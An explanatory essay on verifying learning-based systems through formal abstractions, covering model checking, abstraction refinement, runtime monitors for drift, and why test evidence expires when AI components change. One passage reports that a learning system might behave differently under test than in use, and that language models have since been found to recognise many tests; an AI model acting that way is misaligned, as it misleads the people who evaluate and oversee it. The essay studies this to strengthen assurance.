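# Verifying learning-based systems through formal abstractions, and where the abstractions stop matching the system

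## What a homomorphic image is and which properties carry back to the system

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property, for instance that a railway controller never lets two trains onto the same stretch of track. One widely used method, model checking, searches every state the system can reach and either confirms the property or finds a counterexample, a run of the system that violates it. The search is feasible only for models of limited size, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables and components. Engineers therefore often prove the property on a smaller model, the abstraction, and carry the result back to the concrete system, meaning the real system or their most detailed description of it.

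Whether a property proved of the abstraction also holds for the system depends on how the two correspond. This is harder to establish now that many systems contain a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules an engineer wrote. Examples are a neural network that reads a camera and a language model that picks the next action. Such a component is usually too large to describe in full, so the abstraction omits much of it. The component or its surroundings also usually change after the proof, as developers retrain it, compress it or deploy it in a new setting. These changes are usually called drift.

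The theory relating a system to its abstraction is older than learned components. It grew out of work on checking circuits and communication protocols, and its central paper is *Model Checking and Abstraction* by Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994). They recall that a 1983 model checker verified a protocol with 20 states. Using abstraction, they verified an arithmetic circuit with more than 10^1300 reachable states. A much smaller example can illustrate the ideas they used.

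### Transition systems and abstraction maps

A transition system consists of a set of states and a set of steps. Some states are initial states, where a run may begin. Each step is a pair of states (s, t), meaning that the system can move from s to t.

For example, a delivery robot might have a battery that holds a whole number of units from 0 to 9. It starts at 9. Every job uses 2 units, and the robot takes a job whenever it has at least 2. At charge 1 it drives to the dock and recharges to 9. At 0 it is stranded. The logics used in model checking describe only infinite runs, so by convention a state with no way out gets a step to itself. The robot's transition system therefore has ten states, one initial state and ten steps: eight jobs (9 to 7, 8 to 6, through 2 to 0), the recharge from 1 to 9, and the loop at 0. Some of these steps start from charges that the robot never has. The system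 includes a step from charge 8, for example, and whether charge 8 ever occurs has to be determined in the proof.

The property to prove is that the charge never reaches 0. The system has ten states and its only run repeats 9, 7, 5, 3, 1, so we can check this without an abstraction. A reader can then compare each abstract model's result with the known answer.

An abstraction map h sends each concrete state to the abstract state that represents it. Choosing h means sorting the concrete states into groups. A natural first attempt for the robot uses three groups: *empty* for charge 0, *low* for charge 1, and *working* for charges 2 to 9.

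The homomorphism condition ties the steps of the two models together. It has two parts:

- if s is an initial state of the concrete system, then h(s) is an initial state of the abstract model;
- if the concrete system has a step from s to t, then the abstract model has a step from h(s) to h(t).

An abstract model that meets this condition is a homomorphic image of the system. In mathematics, a homomorphism is a map that preserves structure, which here is the set of steps. (The systems engineer A. Wayne Wymore used homomorphic images, in a somewhat different form, in the theory of testing.) The grouping of states must also fit the property being checked. If the property mentions charge 0, no group may mix charge 0 with other charges, because the abstract model could not then express the property. Meseguer's *Appendix to Lecture 26* includes this requirement in its definition of a homomorphism.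 Whatever holds of a state must hold of its image, and in a "strong" homomorphism, whatever holds of the image must also hold of the state.

The condition requires the abstract model to have a step wherever the system has one, but it allows extra steps, so many abstract models satisfy it for the same map. The tightest of them, existential abstraction, has a step from group A to group B exactly when some member of A has a step to some member of B. For the robot's three groups, the result is as follows.

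| Abstract step | Concrete steps behind it |
|---|---|
| *working* to *working* | 9 to 7, 8 to 6, 7 to 5, 6 to 4, 5 to 3, 4 to 2 |
| *working* to *low* | 3 to 1 |
| *working* to *empty* | 2 to 0 |
| *low* to *working* | 1 to 9 |
| *empty* to *empty* | 0 to 0 |

Any model that contains these steps and more is a looser over-approximation, which allows every behaviour of the robot and some that the robot lacks. Engineers often have to use a looser one because computing the tightest model directly requires a representation of the full concrete system, and the lack of such a representation is the reason for abstracting. Clarke and colleagues avoided this problem by working from the program text, abstracting each elementary operation separately and then combining the results. This loses precision. For example, two conditions may each hold for some charge between 2 and 9 without any single charge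 meeting both, and abstracting them separately then adds a step that no concrete step justifies. However, the method never leaves out a necessary step, and the results below depend only on that.

### Which properties carry back

Suppose the robot could reach charge 0 by a run s0, s1, ..., sn. The first part of the condition makes h(s0) an initial state of the abstract model. The second part makes each consecutive pair in h(s0), h(s1), ..., h(sn) a step of the abstract model. So this sequence is a run of the abstract model, and it ends at *empty*. If a model checker has found that no run of the abstract model ends at *empty*, then no such run of the robot exists.

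That completes the argument for safety properties, which have the form "nothing bad ever happens". The 1994 theorem generalises it. Clarke and colleagues considered a temporal logic that can describe what happens "on every path" or "on some path", and proved that any property built with only "on every path" carries back. If it is true of the abstract model, it is true of the concrete system. These properties include "something good eventually happens on every run" as well as safety. The property must be translated into a statement about concrete states. For example, "the abstract state is *working*" becomes "the charge is a whole number from 2 to 9", since that is all we can infer about the robot.

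A property that is false in the abstract model may be either true or false in the system. For example, the three-group model contains the run *working*, *empty*, although the robot never runs flat. Grumberg, in *Abstractions and Reductions in Model Checking*, calls this one-way transfer weak preservation, and explains that people accept it because it permits much larger reductions than a two-way guarantee would. A method is sound if its "proved" verdicts are always true of the concrete system, given the stated assumptions. A sound method can still raise false alarms, but these are less serious than wrong proofs. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) describes how an annual contest for program-checking tools reflects this in its scoring, with 2 points awarded for a correct proof, 16 deducted for a false alarm and 32 deducted for a wrong proof.

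Properties of the other kind, "something can happen", do not carry back, because a possibility found in the model may come from one of the extra steps. The three-group model can step from *working* to *working* indefinitely, so in the model the robot can do jobs for ever without visiting the dock, while the real robot can do only four. Some properties that engineers care about a good deal are affected. Grumberg gives the example of a system that can return to a reset state from every state it can reach. This requirement combines "on every path" with "on some path", so a successful check on an over-approximation does not establish it.

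Freedom from deadlock, meaning that the system never gets stuck, fails to carry back for the same reason, since an added step can hide a dead end. Clarke and colleagues advise proving the stronger property that the system does make progress. In a footnote, one of them says this "is what you really want to do anyway", because he prefers systems that will do something useful to those that might. Dead ends can also make the theorem itself fail. Meseguer points out that a run that stops has no infinite counterpart, so a claim about all infinite runs does not cover it. His remedy is to add a step from each stuck state to itself, the convention already applied at charge 0.

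Possibilities carry over in the opposite direction, so if the concrete system can reach a state, the abstract model can reach the corresponding abstract state. As in the safety argument, if the abstract model cannot reach *empty*, the robot cannot reach charge 0.

Properties of every kind carry in both directions only if the correspondence is exact, and the standard notion of exactness is bisimulation. Two states are bisimilar if the same basic facts hold of both and every step from either has a matching step from the other, leading to states that are again bisimilar. For a grouping, this means that if one member of a group can step into another group, all members can. The three-group model fails this test because charge 2 can step to *empty* and charge 9, in the same group, cannot.

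Requiring an abstraction to be exact limits how much it can shrink the system, as the robot shows. If the only fact of interest is whether the charge is 0, the odd charges 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 are all bisimilar, since each leads only to odd charges. But 2, 4, 6 and 8 are at different distances from 0 and must stay separate, so the ten states shrink to six. If the property also mentions docking at charge 1, no two charges are bisimilar and all ten states remain. Clarke and colleagues, whose version of exactness is stricter, reported that requiring it "generally allows very little simplification" and left most of the details out of their paper.

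Control engineers make a similar distinction when they design a controller on the abstract model instead of checking an existing one. In *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) call an abstraction complete if a suitable controller exists for it if and only if one exists for the real system. A sound abstraction guarantees only that a controller found on it will work on the real system, so a controller may still exist even if the search finds nothing.

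### Spurious counterexamples and refinement

A counterexample in the abstract model is spurious if the concrete system cannot produce it, as with the run *working*, *empty*. Refinement removes such a run by splitting an abstract state, and *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) showed how to automate this. The procedure builds an initial abstraction from the conditions in the program and model-checks it. If the property holds, the theorem implies that it also holds in the concrete system, and the procedure stops. If the check yields a counterexample, the procedure tests whether the concrete system can follow it. If so, it reports a bug to the user; otherwise, it uses the counterexample to choose which abstract state to split and checks the refined model.

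The test follows the counterexample forward through sets of concrete states. For the robot it starts with the initial charges in *working*, which gives the set {9}. One step later the set is {7}. The counterexample requires the next state to be *empty*, and {7} contains no 0, so the run breaks off there and is spurious. The procedure then looks inside the group where it broke off and sorts its members into three sets:

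- charges that the run can actually reach, here only 9;
- charges that have a step into the next group, here only 2;
- the rest, 3 to 8.

The abstract step from *working* to *empty* exists because of charge 2, but the robot enters *working* at charge 9. Any split that puts 9 and 2 into different groups removes this counterexample.

Of the ways to split the group in two, 64 do so, because each of the six remaining charges can go on either side. Only the split into odd charges (3, 5, 7, 9) and even charges (2, 4, 6, 8) finishes the proof. With this split, the abstract model has these steps.

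| Abstract step | Concrete steps behind it |
|---|---|
| *odd* to *odd* | 9 to 7, 7 to 5, 5 to 3 |
| *odd* to *low* | 3 to 1 |
| *low* to *odd* | 1 to 9 |
| *even* to *even* | 8 to 6, 6 to 4, 4 to 2 |
| *even* to *empty* | 2 to 0 |
| *empty* to *empty* | 0 to 0 |

The robot starts in *odd*. From there the four-state abstract model can reach only *odd* and *low*, so it never reaches *empty*, and by the safety argument neither does the robot.

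An automatic procedure would probably take longer to reach a valid proof. Finding the coarsest split that removes a given counterexample is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known. Clarke and colleagues' program therefore uses a shortcut that puts the undecided states on the same side as those with the step that causes the counterexample. Applied to the robot, the shortcut first separates 9 from the rest. The next counterexample runs through 7, and the procedure separates 7, then 5, then 3. After four rounds it has a valid proof with seven abstract states, though four would have been enough.

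Seeing that parity is what matters takes some insight into the arithmetic. The 1994 paper applies the same idea to a harder case, a circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers and is too complex for the model checker to handle directly. The check kept only the remainders after division by 5, 7, 9, 11 and 32. No two of these numbers share a factor, and their product, 110,880, exceeds the 65,536 possible outputs, so the five remainders together determine the output uniquely. The verification took just under half an hour on a workstation of the time. As the paper points out, a circuit that always reported overflow would still have passed. Ruling out that error took another abstraction, which kept only the approximate size of each number.

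The robot's four-state model also can't be used to prove that the robot always gets back to the dock eventually, although this is true. It is an on-every-path property, so it would carry back to the robot if it held in the model. But the model has a loop from *odd* to *odd*, and a run that circles there never docks. Excluding that run requires keeping 9, 7, 5 and 3 all separate, because any group containing two of them creates a loop. So whether an abstraction is good enough depends on the property, and proving one property on a model is no evidence that the model suits another.

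The refinement cycle always ends on a finite system because groups of states can be split only finitely many times. Clarke and colleagues applied it to a Fujitsu multimedia processor design with about 500 latches (one-bit storage elements), which two other model checkers could not handle. After three refinements, their program found a previously unnoticed bug. A battery's charge measured on a continuous scale has infinitely many states, so the cycle may never end. Dividing the scale into cells brings back the problem of size. According to Samari and colleagues, the computing resources needed for the finite model typically grow exponentially with the number of quantities it tracks.

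### A planner that changes after the proof

Suppose the robot chooses its routes with a learned planner. When the engineers made their proof, every route the planner chose cost 2 units. The developers have since retrained the planner, and it now sometimes picks a route that costs 3.

The concrete system can now also step from 9 to 6, 7 to 4, 5 to 2 and 3 to 0, and it has other new steps from the even charges. The four-state model has no step from *odd* to *even* or from *odd* to *empty*, so the homomorphism condition fails. The proof is still correct for the abstract model, but it no longer carries back to this robot, which can go 9, 6, 4, 2, 0.

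The step from 9 to 6 is also a warning. A runtime monitor is a program that checks each step of the running system against what the abstract model allows. Here it would read the charge before and after every job, apply the abstraction map to both readings, and look for the resulting step in the table. The step from 9 to 6 becomes *odd* to *even*, which is not in the table, so the monitor raises an alarm. If the following jobs use 2 units each, the battery is still three jobs from empty at that point.

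The monitor's warning time depends on when the robot first takes a route that uses more charge than the model allows. If that route starts at charge 7, the alarm comes two jobs before the battery reaches 0. At charge 5 it comes one job before, and at charge 3 there is no warning, because the step from 3 to 0 is both the first departure from the model and the failure. The alarm is also useful only if something can act on it. The robot as described recharges only at charge 1, so if it is stopped at 6, a person or a new rule has to send it to the dock.

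The choice of abstraction matters as much for the monitor as for the proof, because a coarser model permits more behaviour and the monitor therefore detects less drift. With the three original groups, the monitor would never have raised an alarm, since that model allows both the step from 9 to 6 (*working* to *working*) and the step from 3 to 0 (*working* to *empty*).

Some changes to the planner leave the proof valid. Suppose the retrained planner sometimes used 4 units when it had at least 4, and otherwise used 2. The robot could then go from 9 units to 5, from 7 to 3 and from 5 to 1. The four-state model already has steps corresponding to all of these, so the proof covers the new planner without further work. An abstract model covers every system whose steps all correspond to steps in the model, so the proof still applies after an update if the new behaviour fits the model, regardless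 of exactly how many units each route uses.

### Models with probabilities

A Markov chain can describe how often each step happens. It is a transition system in which every step has a probability that depends only on the current state. Suppose that the retrained planner spends 3 units on one job in ten, regardless of earlier jobs, and always spends 2 when only 2 are left. From 9 the robot then goes to 7 with probability 0.9 and to 6 with probability 0.1, and lower charges follow the same pattern. Working upwards from the lowest charge gives the probability of running flat before the next visit to the dock: 0.1 from charge 3, 0.19 from charge 5, about 0.26 from charge 7 and about 0.32 from a full battery.

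In a Markov decision process, or MDP, the probabilities of the next state depend on the current state and on an action that a controller chooses, such as taking a job or going to the dock. A rule that fixes the action in every state is a policy, and an MDP with a fixed policy is a Markov chain. Samari and colleagues explain that finite abstractions of systems with random behaviour are usually MDPs, because the same action in the same state can lead to several different groups of states. If there is nothing to control, the abstraction is a Markov chain.

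Transition probabilities are often uncertain, and an interval MDP gives a lower and an upper bound for each one. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) describes it as a set of MDPs that differ only in their transition probabilities. At least one distribution must satisfy the bounds, so *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (2026) requires the lower bounds on transitions out of a state to add up to at most 1 and the upper bounds to at least 1. When the lower and upper bounds are equal everywhere, the model is an ordinary MDP.

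The idea of giving transition probabilities as intervals goes back to *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Givan, Leach and Dean, 1997), which uses intervals in two ways. They can express uncertainty about the probabilities, and they can span the different probabilities of states in the same group. The robot's *odd* group illustrates the second use. The chance of moving to an even charge is 0.1 from 9, 7 or 5 and 0 from 3, so the interval for *odd* to *even* is 0 to 0.1. The interval for *odd* to *empty* is also 0 to 0.1, because the chance is 0.1 from 3 and 0 from the other charges. For *odd* to *odd* and *odd* to *low*, the interval is 0 to 0.9.

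The true value must lie between the best and worst outcomes computed over all probabilities within the intervals. For the chance of running flat before docking, these intervals give a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1. In the worst case, the model stays in *odd* with probability 0.9 and drops to *empty* with probability 0.1 at every step until it is empty. No actual charge level allows this, because only 3 can drop straight to 0 and the robot never stays at 3. The upper bound is correct but useless. It is the probabilistic equivalent of a spurious counterexample and has the same fix, which is to refine the abstraction. Keeping the charges separate brings the answer back to 0.32.

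All of this assumes known probabilities or sound bounds on them. Samari and colleagues stress that building a finite abstraction normally requires an accurate model of the system, which engineers often lack, and they survey the large literature on using measured data instead. Finite data cannot include everything the system might do, so an interval estimated from a thousand jobs comes with further conditions, typically a confidence level and the assumption that later jobs resemble the recorded ones.

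### Three ways the correspondence fails

Sometimes the model never matched the system. If a job really uses 2.2 units, the gauge rounds down to whole numbers, and the engineers wrote 2 in their model, then the true charge falls from 9 to 6.8, 4.6, 2.4 and 0.2, and the display reads 9, 6, 4, 2, 0. The model predicts 7 after the first job, so the robot never satisfied the homomorphism condition and the proof never applied to it. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) is the main reference here for a similar mismatch in neural networks. Proofs usually treat a network as computing with exact real numbers, while the installed network computes with rounded ones.

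In other cases the correspondence holds at first and then the learned component changes, as the route planner did. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) describes a less obvious form of this in software agents that keep learning. An agent trains mostly in a main corridor, where its abstraction is accurate. Later it comes to value a shortcut it had rarely visited. The abstraction itself may be no worse than before, but the agent now spends its time where the model is weakest. The paper concludes that an abstraction for such agents must be a "continuously maintained contract" between the model and the real environment.

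The surroundings can also change while the component stays the same. For example, the robot moves to a building with a steep ramp, and a route that used to take 2 units now takes 3. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) proposes a test that engineers can run before relying on the old proof. They record new runs in the changed environment, infer which transition probabilities are plausible, and measure to what extent these fall within the verified model's intervals. The result is a degree of agreement, so someone still has to decide how much is enough.

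A monitor cannot distinguish these failures, because the readings 9, 6, 4, 2, 0 fit the gauge that rounds down, the retrained planner and the building with the ramp equally well. The repairs have little in common. The bad gauge requires a new model, and every result that relied on the old one is in doubt. For the planner, it may be enough to check the new version's steps against the existing table. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes, for larger systems, between updates that respect the component's agreed interface, which may need only local re-checking, and changes to the boundary of the abstraction, which can invalidate several conclusions at once. It leaves the rules for deciding between the two to future work.

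## Test surrogates in systems engineering and the argument that learning invalidates them

Engineers who build aircraft, satellites or weapons mostly run tests rather than prove theorems about a finite model. They test whatever is available at the time, such as a simulation, a cheap prototype or an early production unit on a test range. Systems engineers call this stand-in a verification model. Test results carry over to the finished product only if the verification model corresponds to it, just as a proof about an abstraction carries over only if the abstraction matches the system. In 2021 three systems engineers argued that learning breaks this correspondence and so removes the confidence gained from earlier tests.

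### Verification on images of the system

One of the three, Alejandro Salado, had helped develop the theory the argument starts from. Salado and Farkhondehmaal (2018), in *A Mathematical Framework to Apply Tradespace Exploration to the Design of Verification*, build on Wymore's systems theory. For a system and each of its parts, they collect the homomorphic images, meaning all the models that engineers might use to verify it. These can include a mathematical model, a prototype and the final product, since every system is a homomorphic image of itself. Each image has a finite list of parameters to verify, for example one for each requirement. A verification activity is a pair (p, r), where p is a parameter and r is a procedure for finding out about it.

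Suppose engineers have three images of a camera drone (a simulation, a prototype and the finished aircraft), two parameters (flight time and the share of cars it detects) and two procedures (a calculation and a flight test). These combine into 12 possible verification activities, although some make no sense, such as a flight test of a simulation. A verification strategy is a choice of activities and the order in which engineers do them. The order matters because an activity is useful only for what it adds to existing knowledge. A prototype test has little value once the finished aircraft has passed the same test. Salado had earlier tried a simpler version of the method on a satellite's optical instrument, and found a test plan that cost 20% less than the industry benchmark at lower risk to the customer.

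Salado and Farkhondehmaal add a Bayesian network to calculate what engineers learn from a strategy. The network is a graph whose nodes represent uncertain facts and whose links represent conditional probabilities. Some nodes stand for "this component has no errors" and others for "this activity ended in a pass". Suppose the engineers believe the drone's camera unit is error-free with probability 0.8. They have a test that an error-free unit passes with probability 0.95 and a faulty one with probability 0.3. If the unit passes, the probability that it is error-free rises to 0.76 / (0.76 + 0.06), or about 0.93.

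The set contains only true images by definition, but the definition does not show how an engineer can find out whether a given prototype is one. Wach tries to make the relation explicit in *Study of Equivalence in Systems Engineering within the Frame of Verification*. In his scheme, a homomorphism preserves structure between two descriptions of the same kind, such as those of two mechanical springs. An isomorphism also pairs everything one to one, and his example is a spring and an electric circuit. A parameter morphism relates the numerical values of the two systems, such as the spring's stiffness and the corresponding value in the circuit. *A Systems Theoretic Approach to Online Machine Learning* (2024) defines a homomorphism between systems described only by inputs and outputs as two maps, one from inputs to inputs and one from outputs to outputs.

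Wach's running example is a waterproof yellow light with an on/off switch. His candidate verification models include a pressure vessel, a hand-held radio and a waterproof bag of fireflies. The bag of fireflies glows and keeps water out, so it could stand in for the light in tests of those two requirements, but it can't be used to test the switch because it doesn't have one. As with abstractions in model checking, a stand-in that suits one property may be useless for another.

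### The argument from learning

Salado and his two co-authors reason as follows:

1. A traditional system preserves its behaviour. Apart from wear, it gives the same outputs for the same inputs throughout its service life.
2. When such a system does change, somebody outside it has acted, for instance by redesigning a part or installing an upgrade. The engineers know about the change and can adapt their verification models in advance.
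3. A system that learns in service changes from within, through its dealings with its surroundings, and nobody has to do anything to it.
4. A model that was a homomorphic image of the system before the change may therefore no longer be one.
5. The confidence that engineers gained from tests on that model is then void.

One of their examples is a car that learns its owner's driving style from records of acceleration and route choice. The manufacturer tested the car as it left the factory, but after some months on the road it drives differently.

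According to the 2021 argument, letting the models learn too, so that the simulation of the car changes as the car does, would create another verification problem. Engineers would have to verify that the simulation adapts correctly, which requires another model, and that model would have to adapt as well. Each layer adds its own errors. Suppose a conclusion depends on ten images, each with an independent 2% chance of failing to match the system. The probability that all ten match is about 0.82. If each also depends on a second check with the same error rate, the probability drops to about 0.67. Salado and his co-authors expect the full calculation to be close to infeasible with current technology, at least in the time that projects allow for verification.

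The regress stops, however, at any layer that does not learn. A small fixed program can compare the simulation's predictions with the car's recorded behaviour, and engineers can verify that program once by ordinary methods. This program is a runtime monitor, like the one for the delivery robot's battery. It can reveal that the simulation no longer matches the car, but it cannot guarantee that the two will match in future, because it checks only past behaviour.

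The three also doubt that a learning system treats a test as it treats ordinary use. Neural networks can respond differently to inputs that people cannot tell apart, so a system might pick up on differences between test data and field data and develop a separate behaviour for each. They compare this to a student who masters the exam without mastering the subject. The risk grows when a team reuses the same tests across releases, and an attacker could cause the effect deliberately. This was a conjecture in 2021, but language models have since turned out to recognise many tests. The problem is separate from drift, because if a system behaves differently under test, the evidence is misleading from the start, even if nothing changes later.

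Testing a component that never stops learning may change it, because the component also learns from the test. These changes accumulate when engineers test the parts, then the assemblies and then the whole system. According to the 2021 argument, they cannot undo the changes without erasing everything the system had learned up to that point. That is too pessimistic for software, because engineers can save a copy before the test and restore it afterwards. However, restoring the copy doesn't undo effects outside the software, such as hardware wear or records in another system.

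Salado and his co-authors suggest that engineers keep updating a probability distribution over the system's performance as it changes, and that design and verification may have to merge. In *A Systems-Theoretical Formalization of Closed Systems*, a paper with two of the same authors, Shadab, Cody and colleagues (2023) propose drawing the system's boundary around both the learner and the surroundings it learns from. A change that seemed unexplained then becomes ordinary behaviour of the larger system. In systems theory, a closed system exchanges nothing with its environment. No engineered system is completely closed, so Shadab and colleagues define weaker forms, such as functional closure, in which inputs beyond a certain minimal set make no difference to the outputs. They present these definitions as a first step, and a verification method based on them has yet to be developed.

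### Two drones watching the same street

*Pairing Bayesian Methods and Systems Theory to Enable Test and Evaluation* (Wach, Krometis and colleagues, 2022) applies images and Bayesian networks to Silverfish, a fictional weapons system that has a learned component and guards a field with networked munitions. Ground sensors and a drone look for intruders, software estimates how likely each one is to be a combatant, and a human operator decides whether to fire.

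The study concerns the drone, whose camera feeds YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a neural network that finds and labels objects in images. The fielded drone did not exist, so the researchers bought two commercial ones. A Ryze Tello with a 5-megapixel camera represented an early prototype, and a Parrot ANAFI with a 21-megapixel camera represented the first production units. The researchers set the drones up side by side and recorded the same street with both at once. YOLO then labelled the passing vehicles, which stood in for attackers, in each recording. In the researchers' terms, the two tests' missions matched almost exactly, and their hardware matched less closely.

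*Digital Engineering Enhanced T&E of Learning-Based Systems* (Freeman and Wach, 2023) uses a Bayesian network to connect the prototype, the production unit and the fielded system. The probability of an outcome on the better system is the sum, over all possible outcomes on the cheaper one, of each outcome's probability times the probability of the better system's outcome given that one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cheap drone detects 80% of cars. The better drone detects 95% of the cars that the cheap one detects and 60% of those it misses, so its overall detection rate is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.88. An engineer who knows the 95% and 60% figures can keep testing with the cheap drone and calculate the better drone's detection rate from the results. Engineers can estimate those two figures by having both drones watch the same scene, as Wach and colleagues did, but they cannot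 make such paired recordings for the fielded system until it exists.

Neither paper reports a detection rate or an estimate of any of these conditional probabilities. Wach and colleagues describe their data set as small and their article as an introduction to the framework more than a presentation of data, so their statement that success with the cheap drone indicates success with the better one only illustrates how the network would work. The study also did not test the 2021 argument, because YOLO was trained before the flights and does not learn while it runs, and the researchers did not compare evidence from before and after a change.

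Freeman and Wach add a rule about what kind of match to look for. They describe a system at several levels of detail. The outermost level lists only its inputs and outputs, and a deeper one shows the components and how they connect. A match at the deeper level implies a match at the outer one, because the same parts connected in the same way respond identically to the same inputs. The reverse does not hold, since many structures can give the same outputs for the same inputs. For example, an electric circuit may reproduce a spring's response to every push, but an engineer can't use it to find out where the metal will crack.

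The rule matters more for learned components than for springs. Two detectors could label every image identically and still diverge after further training on the same data, because training updates their internal weights, which may differ. An input/output match therefore gives assurance only about the current version. A structural match has to include the weights, since two networks with identical layers but different weights can behave quite differently. Testers usually can't establish either kind of match, because they observe outputs for only a sample of inputs.

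Freeman and Wach go further and treat a match between implementations as a sign that the mission will succeed. Their rule alone does not support this, because the surroundings have to match too. A drone identical to the tested one will respond identically to the same inputs, but it will receive different inputs on a battlefield than on a street.

### Which changes void the evidence

The delivery robot shows that, contrary to the 2021 argument, engineers can still have confidence in a safety proof when the model may no longer be an image of the system. The proof lapses only if a change adds behaviour that the abstract model excludes, as the retrained planner's three-unit jobs did. Even then the property may still be true, but the engineers have lost their reason for believing it.

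*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), which proposes a method for evaluating whole AI systems, gives the example of a company that uses an AI agent to issue refunds. A check on the server rejects any refund above a limit, whatever the language model writes. Even if an abstraction of this system lets the model request any amount at any time, it still follows that no refund above the limit is paid out, provided that every refund goes through the check and the check works. The proof assumes nothing about the model, so replacing the model doesn't affect it. Proving that the smaller refunds go to the right customers, however, would require assumptions about what the model does, and any of those could fail at the next update.

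Engineers can also include the learning itself in the abstraction by treating the component's weights as part of the system's state and each learning update as a step. The rules of this larger system never change, so a model that covers all its steps remains an image of it however much the component learns. In this sense a learning system still preserves its behaviour, but it has an enormous number of states. In practice a usable model has to ignore most of what the weights do, so it will support only fairly weak properties. The 2021 argument applies fully to the more common kind of proof, in which engineers treat the component as fixed.

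Tests leave no such room for change, because engineers extend the results from the runs they carried out to other runs by assuming that the system is still the same. The argument is therefore considerably stronger against tests than against proofs.

Even so, test evidence rarely loses all its value. The engineers who were 93% sure of the camera unit might learn of an update and think there is a one in ten chance that it affected the relevant behaviour. If it did, their confidence would return to the original 80%. Overall, their confidence should be 0.9 × 0.93 + 0.1 × 0.8, or about 0.92. It would be lower if they thought the update could make the unit worse than an untested one. Kannan and Salado (2025) take a similar view in *A Theory-driven Interpretation and Elaboration of Verification and Validation*. They treat verification as a way of building knowledge that seldom yields certainty,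 and take it as an axiom that people's confidence depends on the information they have. If the engineers are not told about the update, they will therefore remain 93% sure.

### When test evidence expires

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists the rapid pace of configuration changes among the reasons testers struggle to generalise from particular tests. It recommends formal methods as a complement to physical testing.

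In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and extracted eight assumptions behind them. They then considered how well each assumption holds for AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps, use tools and keep a memory.

| Assumption | What testers rely on | What weakens it in agents |
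|---|---|---|
| Bounded behaviour | Testers can divide behaviour into classes and sample each | Agents construct long sequences of actions as they go |
| Specifiable inputs | Testers know in advance what inputs the system will receive | Agents choose their own sources |
| Fixed connections | The set of tools and services stays as tested | New tools and sub-agents can join after deployment |
| Repeatability | Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | An early variation alters every later step |
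| Evidence currency | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Memory alters behaviour without any declared change |
| Stable objective | The goal stays as it was when testers designed the test | Agents split goals up and reorder them |
| Composability | A component's test results still hold inside the whole | Agents feed one another outputs that no tester specified |
| Supervisability | A human operator can understand and stop the system | Speed, opacity and delegation leave too little time |

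The 2021 argument is mainly about whether test evidence stays up to date. Richard and colleagues give the example of a system that maintains a picture of activity at sea and passes it from one officer's watch to the next. Mixed in with the observations are the system's own earlier inferences, which affect what it does later. The software version has not changed, so configuration control records no change and nobody orders a new test. Freezing the memory would keep the evidence valid, but the system's usefulness depends on that memory.

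Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the system as certified, periodically replaying a sample of live inputs through it, and comparing the results with those of the fielded version. They also suggest that a measured change in behaviour should be enough to reopen the approval, even without a declared update. A difference from the frozen copy is not necessarily a violation, and they leave open how large a change should trigger a new test. They inferred the weaknesses in the table from descriptions of agents and testing methods, and did not measure them in operation.

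*Beyond Component Testing* (2026) uses the term "evidence decay" and adds two more causes, namely changes to the tools an agent calls and shifts in its surroundings or workload. In all these cases, a claim made at release can become outdated even though the system has never failed a release test.

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) repeated a bias audit of language models to measure how its results changed over time. The models decided whether to invest in start-ups, and how much, when the founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 model calls in all. By the second round, the providers had retired two of the original four models and withdrawn a third from the access route the audit used. The fourth was still available under the same name, but its pattern of bias was significantly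 different.

In all 16 model runs across the three rounds, however, founders from elite universities received more money. The size of this advantage fell to about four fifths of its original value in the surviving model and varied among the successors of the others. Coarse abstractions often remain valid after more precise ones fail, but here no proof guaranteed that the finding would hold. Facchini learned that the advantage had persisted only by repeating the audit, and attributes this to something the whole class of models shares.

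The providers made these changes, so they came from outside the models. The 2021 argument treats outside changes as manageable because the engineers know about them, but customers who buy access to a language model often don't. Facchini found that providers promise between zero and six months' notice, in documents they can edit, and that they missed the promised period in both cases that could be checked. New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year. Whether a change began inside or outside the system therefore matters less than whether the people relying on the evidence know about it.

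Facchini recommends auditing a model whenever it changes, rather than at fixed intervals, and recording with every response the version that produced it. Aviation already has a detailed rule of this type in DO-330, a standard for qualifying software tools. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a tool must be requalified after a change unless the applicant demonstrates that the change does not affect the relation between the tool's outputs and the certification objectives. This is close to the condition under which a proof on an abstraction remains valid after the system changes. For a large learned component, the demonstration may be as hard as the original proof, so it matters a great deal who has to provide it.

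Srivastava proposes attaching to each piece of evidence the exact configuration tested, an expiry date and a list of the parts the result depends on. Changing a part then invalidates only the results that depend on it. Srivastava states that the scheme has not been empirically validated. Its weak point is probably the list, because in a system built around a language model, a small wording change in one instruction can affect behaviour almost anywhere.

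*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) takes a similar approach to evaluation results. Evaluators can often reuse task definitions, scoring procedures and evidence about unchanged parts, but claims about a model's outputs need new evidence when the model changes materially. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) proposes sorting old findings by asking which part of each conclusion depends on the tested system being similar to the current one. Scores, and claims that a system cannot do a task, tend to become outdated quickly, while findings about people and institutions may last longer. An old result remains good evidence about the system the researchers tested.

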